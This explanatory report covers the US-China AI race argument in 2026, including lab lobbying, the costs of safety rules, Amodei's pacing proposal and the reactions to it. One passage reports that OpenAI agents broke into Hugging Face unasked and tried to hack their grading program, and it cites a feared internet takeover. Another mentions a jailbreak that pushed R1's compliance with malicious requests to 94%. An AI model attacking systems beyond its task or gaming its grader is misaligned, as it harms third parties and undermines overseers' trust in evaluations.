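The size of the American advantage in compute depends on what is counted. Alexander puts the total at about ten times China's. He also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in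 2027. It also cites a study estimating that stricter controls would leave the US with roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The Huawei figures understate the compute available to Chinese labs, which also train on American chips that they stockpiled, smuggled or rented abroad. Anthropic points to a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in Southeast Asia, which the controls did not then prevent.

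Chinese labs' low spending is weak evidence about their intentions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on scale would make no sense for labs with so little capital and so few advanced chips, a shortage partly caused by export controls. The labs may be holding back because they don't want to race to AGI or because they lack the chips and capital to do so. In the second case, China might start racing once it had the chips.

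How much China's aims matter depends on what a country gains by racing. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, the US should race even if China doesn't, because it would get 4 instead of 3, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence wouldn't affect the decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner and might be worthwhile only against an opponent certain to race. If they are right, evidence about China's aims matters a great deal, and so does the chance that an American race would change those aims.

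### OpenAI's requests and Anthropic's warning

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every proposal. Abiri quotes its warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The link between that threat and each request varies in strength:

- OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centers and energy supply, so that the US would stay ahead. This is the strongest link, since compute is where the American advantage lies.
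- It wanted freedom to train on copyrighted work. Otherwise, it wrote, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". The argument needs Chinese developers to use such work freely and American labs to fall behind without it. A license fee would satisfy neither condition, because the labs could pay and carry on training.
- It wanted relief from state AI laws, on the grounds that they slow American companies in a contest with China. That depends on how much the laws would cost.
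- It wanted government agencies to use more AI, so that democratic AI would prevail over the authoritarian kind. Agencies' purchases would do little to improve OpenAI's models, though they would help if the contest is over who uses AI best.

OpenAI would have wanted all of this even if China had no AI industry. But every item would also have helped Google and Anthropic, so OpenAI would have gained little ground on its American rivals. It was citing China to oppose the demands of copyright holders and state legislatures, which affect all the labs. This fits the claim that companies cite China for commercial ends better than the narrower charge that they do so to excuse their rivalry with one another.

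Anthropic cites safety in arguing that the US and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, roughly two to three times the average lead that Epoch AI measured. It proposes closing loopholes in the export controls, promoting American AI abroad and stopping distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. It warns that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

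The part about governments soon proved right. The day after K3 appeared, Sacks called its results "concerning" and argued for hands-off regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Anthropic has much less support for the part about companies, that American labs become less careful as Chinese ones approach. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to worry about Chinese labs, but they don't show how American labs respond to competition from them. Anthropic names no case in which an American lab became less careful for this reason, and its own conduct suggests otherwise, since it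 limited Mythos Preview to selected partners when it thought Chinese labs were only months behind.

Commercial pressure of this kind is probably stronger between American companies, which compete for the same business customers. Anthropic says businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the leading closed ones. In its favorable scenario for 2028, the few labs that lead the world are all American. Those labs could still be weeks apart, and none of the policies Anthropic recommends would reduce the pressure between them.

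Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese labs to talent, evasion of export controls and distillation, and Mowshowitz judged K3 to be "somewhat distilled". If copying is important to their progress, each American advance also helps the Chinese labs. That complicates the case for speed, much as Aschenbrenner's fear of theft did.

Google DeepMind has put less weight on beating China, though Google itself wrote in a March 2025 submission of a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. In July 2026 DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body under federal oversight, similar to the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and legal requirements could follow. Jack Clark, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that Hassabis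 called this a starting point for shared international standards. Clark welcomed the plan and thought Anthropic's similar proposals somewhat tougher.

Meta has made the China argument through groups it funds, but it disagrees with Anthropic about chips. A trade association that represents Meta, Amazon and Microsoft has resisted tighter export controls.

### Would safety rules lose the race?

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The next year Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. Advertisements for the moratorium said "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare.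 The House passed the moratorium, but it did not become law. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, also ran advertisements about the race. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

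Opponents of regulation drew the same conclusion after R1 and K3 as they had in 2024, when Chinese models were well behind, so their warnings are poor evidence of how large the gap is. The opponents could still be right about the rules if complying with them is expensive enough.

Alexander, who accepts that there is a race and wants the US to win it, estimated what AI safety rules would cost. The leading proposals of 2025, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already did similar testing, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, which is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like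 GPT-6. People at the labs told him that staffing, complexity and delay would raise the cost to about 1%, and he added another 1% for the next round of rules. At that total, a tenfold American lead over China in compute would shrink to about 9.8 times.

He also estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one or two years. By that estimate, a 2% cost sets American labs back by three to six days. Large sales of Nvidia chips to China, by contrast, would cut the advantage to about 1.7 times, leaving a lead of roughly three to six months. Yet Sacks, who opposed safety rules because of China, also worked to loosen the chip controls. Alexander takes this as a sign that the people warning loudest about regulation have not thought seriously about the race. Sacks argues that America wins when the world, including Chinese AI, runs on American technology. But by that standard, a safety test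 in California would hardly affect whether America wins either.

The calculation has weak points. Measured gaps of three to eight months are much shorter than the one or two years Alexander derives from compute, so the US has less room for delay than he assumed. A rule can also delay a lab without costing it much money. A compulsory 30-day review would use up a quarter of a four-month lead in released models, although the lab could keep training its next model while it waited. Alexander himself thinks that rules on the everyday use of AI, such as Colorado's requirement that schools and businesses assess their systems for discrimination every year, could do more damage, because China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster. His figures also cover only modest rules, not a deliberate slowdown of AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would propose later in 2026.

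## Calls to slow down and what they showed, September to December 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei asked AI companies, including his own, to slow down. In January he had thought this fundamentally impossible, because he expected autocracies to carry on if democracies slowed (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). Between January and September, China did nothing to make slowing easier, and its best models moved closer to the American ones.

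Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two other reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

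His remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. It has three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether the lab keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
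- The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei concedes much of what objectors had argued. He writes that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the dangers worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls this race "very real" and admits that a company in the lead, as Anthropic has tried to be, also speeds up the field.

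But he doesn't accept that China is a pretext. According to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, he argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks those projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid and, if nothing went wrong, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

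Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk. But he also estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If they slowed down until that lead was gone, they would gain at most about a year, the shortest delay he hopes for. A longer delay would require slowing China as well, through an agreement or export controls.

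### Rivals agreed and Washington refused

The heads of three competing labs backed Amodei the same day, according to a timeline in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Elon Musk, whose xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed soon afterwards, and Demis Hassabis that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The leaders' agreement is what one would expect if competition among the labs is forcing a pace that none of them likes, but agreeing in public required nothing of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records that in August Mark Zuckerberg had instead stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

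Donald Trump answered the next day. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted some regulation in principle but wanted to keep the American lead over China, "because whoever wins AI wins". He then called the risks a "hoax" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium, saying "we will lose our edge to China". He added that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

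Companies had cited China in 2018 and 2019 to discourage government intervention, but by late 2026 several were asking for limits and politicians were citing China to refuse them. The simple motive claim doesn't explain why politicians kept using the argument after the labs had changed their request, though objectors can say that the industry had spent years teaching it to Washington. Johnson also rejected a moratorium, but Amodei had proposed pacing. Johnson's advice that companies slow themselves down leaves each lab facing competitors that might not do the same, which is the problem Amodei wanted the government to help solve. The White House later moved partway toward the companies' request with its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended outside evaluators across the industry.

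Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump, arguing that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. The worry about influence abroad is reasonable, but pacing would do little about it because the leading American labs already keep their strongest models closed.

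Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little, or for the wrong thing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but points out that every proposal suits Anthropic, which was winning the commercial race and had not delayed its plans to go public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators would restrain a lab. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can fine the bank, whereas poorly paid evaluators based at Anthropic would eventually apply for jobs there. The objection to self-regulation weakened somewhat in November, when Amodei proposed a law to require evaluators and let the government block dangerous training and releases.

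Bauschard accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the US leads in, by how much and for how long. A better model can't produce drones without factories, minerals and engineers. Beijing might also see a growing American lead as a reason to act against Taiwan while it still could. Bauschard finds it contradictory that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but imagines Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. Amodei is more careful than that, since he raises military domination only for the case in which China keeps control of its AI.

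Chinese commentators questioned the motives behind the calls to slow down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thought American companies wanted to stop competitors from closing the gap. Amodei had given him grounds for this view by asking for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay as his call to slow down. Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down", because each wants the others to do it.

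### A worked example of a pause

A simplified example shows when a lab has reason to worry about an American rival and when about a Chinese one. Suppose lab A leads another American lab, B, by two months and the best Chinese lab by eight months. The eight-month figure is CAISI's estimate from April 2026. Each lab makes one month of progress per month, except while it pauses, when it makes none. The last column assumes instead that Chinese labs advance at half speed whenever American labs stop producing new models for them to copy.

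| Who pauses | A compared with B | Best US lab compared with best Chinese lab | The same, if Chinese labs depend on new US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 months ahead | 8 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| A alone, for 3 months | 1 month behind | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| All US labs, for 3 months | 2 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 6.5 months ahead |
| All US labs, for 10 months | 2 months ahead | 2 months behind | 3 months ahead |

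If A pauses alone for three months, it loses first place to B. The Chinese lab is still five months behind A when the pause ends, so A's reason not to pause first is competition from B. A joint pause of the same length by the American labs removes that reason and still leaves the US five months ahead. It also keeps those labs in the same order, which benefits the leader and lends some support to Karpf's suspicion.

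China becomes the deciding factor in the ten-month pause, because its best lab passes B after six months and A after eight. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view that the US needs a long lead would object to a shorter pause, perhaps even one of five months. Pacing uses up the lead more slowly than a full stop. At half speed, American labs would take 16 months to lose an eight-month lead.

The last column shows why distillation matters. If Chinese labs rely on American models, a joint pause slows them too, and the US is still ahead after ten months. A pause by A alone doesn't slow them, because B keeps releasing models. The half-speed assumption is crude, though, because Chinese labs could keep copying the American models already on sale. They might close much of the gap quickly and slow down only as they drew level, since copying helps much less with overtaking than with catching up.

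Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that a lead of a few months is the wrong thing to protect, because China could erase it overnight by distilling or stealing models. Parrack sees compute as the durable American advantage, at about nine to one. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, after the ten-month pause, the American lab would need a little over two months to draw level with the Chinese lab and about eleven to restore its eight-month lead.

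If this estimate is right and American labs do research nearly twice as fast as Chinese labs, their lead should have grown, but according to several other estimates, it was shrinking by the summer of 2026. Either Chinese labs are copying a great deal, or the extra compute speeds up research less than Parrack thinks. Copying is the more encouraging explanation for anyone who wants to slow down, provided the American labs use the slowdown to improve their security.

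### The labs' own rules and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI and Anthropic had written rules about rivals into their safety policies well before the debate about pacing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need, lets the company adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

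Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a narrower exception. It allowed the company to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. By October 2024, Anthropic had widened the exception to cover "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" that had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

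Neither company's clause singles out China. A competitor in San Francisco would be enough to trigger either one, and so would a Chinese lab. An open-weight model might be the most likely trigger once one is dangerous enough, because users can strip out its safeguards. The clauses don't show whom the companies fear most, but they do show that neither company limited the exception to threats from hostile governments.

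In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally pause training more powerful models if the required safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *Time*, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic again justified a looser rule by pointing to competitors in general. The condition about leading also makes sense in the worked example, where A can stop for up to two months before B overtakes it.

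Nine months later Anthropic did delay training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei revealed the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". He compares the delay with the gap between American labs first, then mentions the gap with China in brackets.

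Anthropic's postponement of a training run probably slowed capabilities progress only slightly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff could keep running experiments and improving their methods in the meantime. One reader of StanislavKrym's post replied that Anthropic was also making a sacrifice by moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

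Waiting before using new models for AI research sounds like a smaller measure, but it could do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. A US lead over China of eight months could cover both delays, but a lead of three months, the lowest of the better estimates for 2026, could not.

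Lifland's group disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and therefore probably requires a deal with China. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the US is serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing. Most people who want a complete pause also want China to join it, as Astral Codex Ten noted in 2025. They see competition with China as a reason to negotiate rather than to go faster.

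### Chinese labs under pressure

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post that spread widely in China. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run models efficiently, and expected AI to match that work within a year. Liu saw "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies' models would advance and end Liu's career even if Liu stopped (translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu also did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

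Liu is one employee, and DeepSeek did not endorse the post or, as far as Zhang knew, ask for its removal. The post is not evidence of what the Chinese government wants. But it suggests that some Chinese researchers also feel they are in a race, and Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu in Chinese technology forums. It also suggests that American talk of staying ahead of China contributes to that feeling. Liu's reasoning resembles that of the American labs, since the pressure Liu describes comes from other companies.

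US policy can affect how fast Chinese labs move. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule targets the rental of chips abroad, a loophole Anthropic had wanted closed in its paper on 2028. Unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips rented abroad.

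If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would then advance at half speed, the rate assumed in the last column of the table. That would give American labs more room to slow down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei answers the worry about China partly this way, by backing three chip bills in Congress. The estimate for Moonshot is a worst case, though, and a company hurt by a rule has reason to emphasize the damage. Some American companies also lose customers under the rule, as some did under the earlier export controls.

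Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when Xi visited Washington in late September. Johnson had expected them to "make commitments to one another", while rejecting any international agency to regulate AI. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help the two governments contain an accident like the one at Hugging Face, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone builds AI.

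A limit on speed would be much harder to agree on. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling", presumably of China's AI progress, to encourage a mutual deal. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", so his plan would face the same objection from Beijing.
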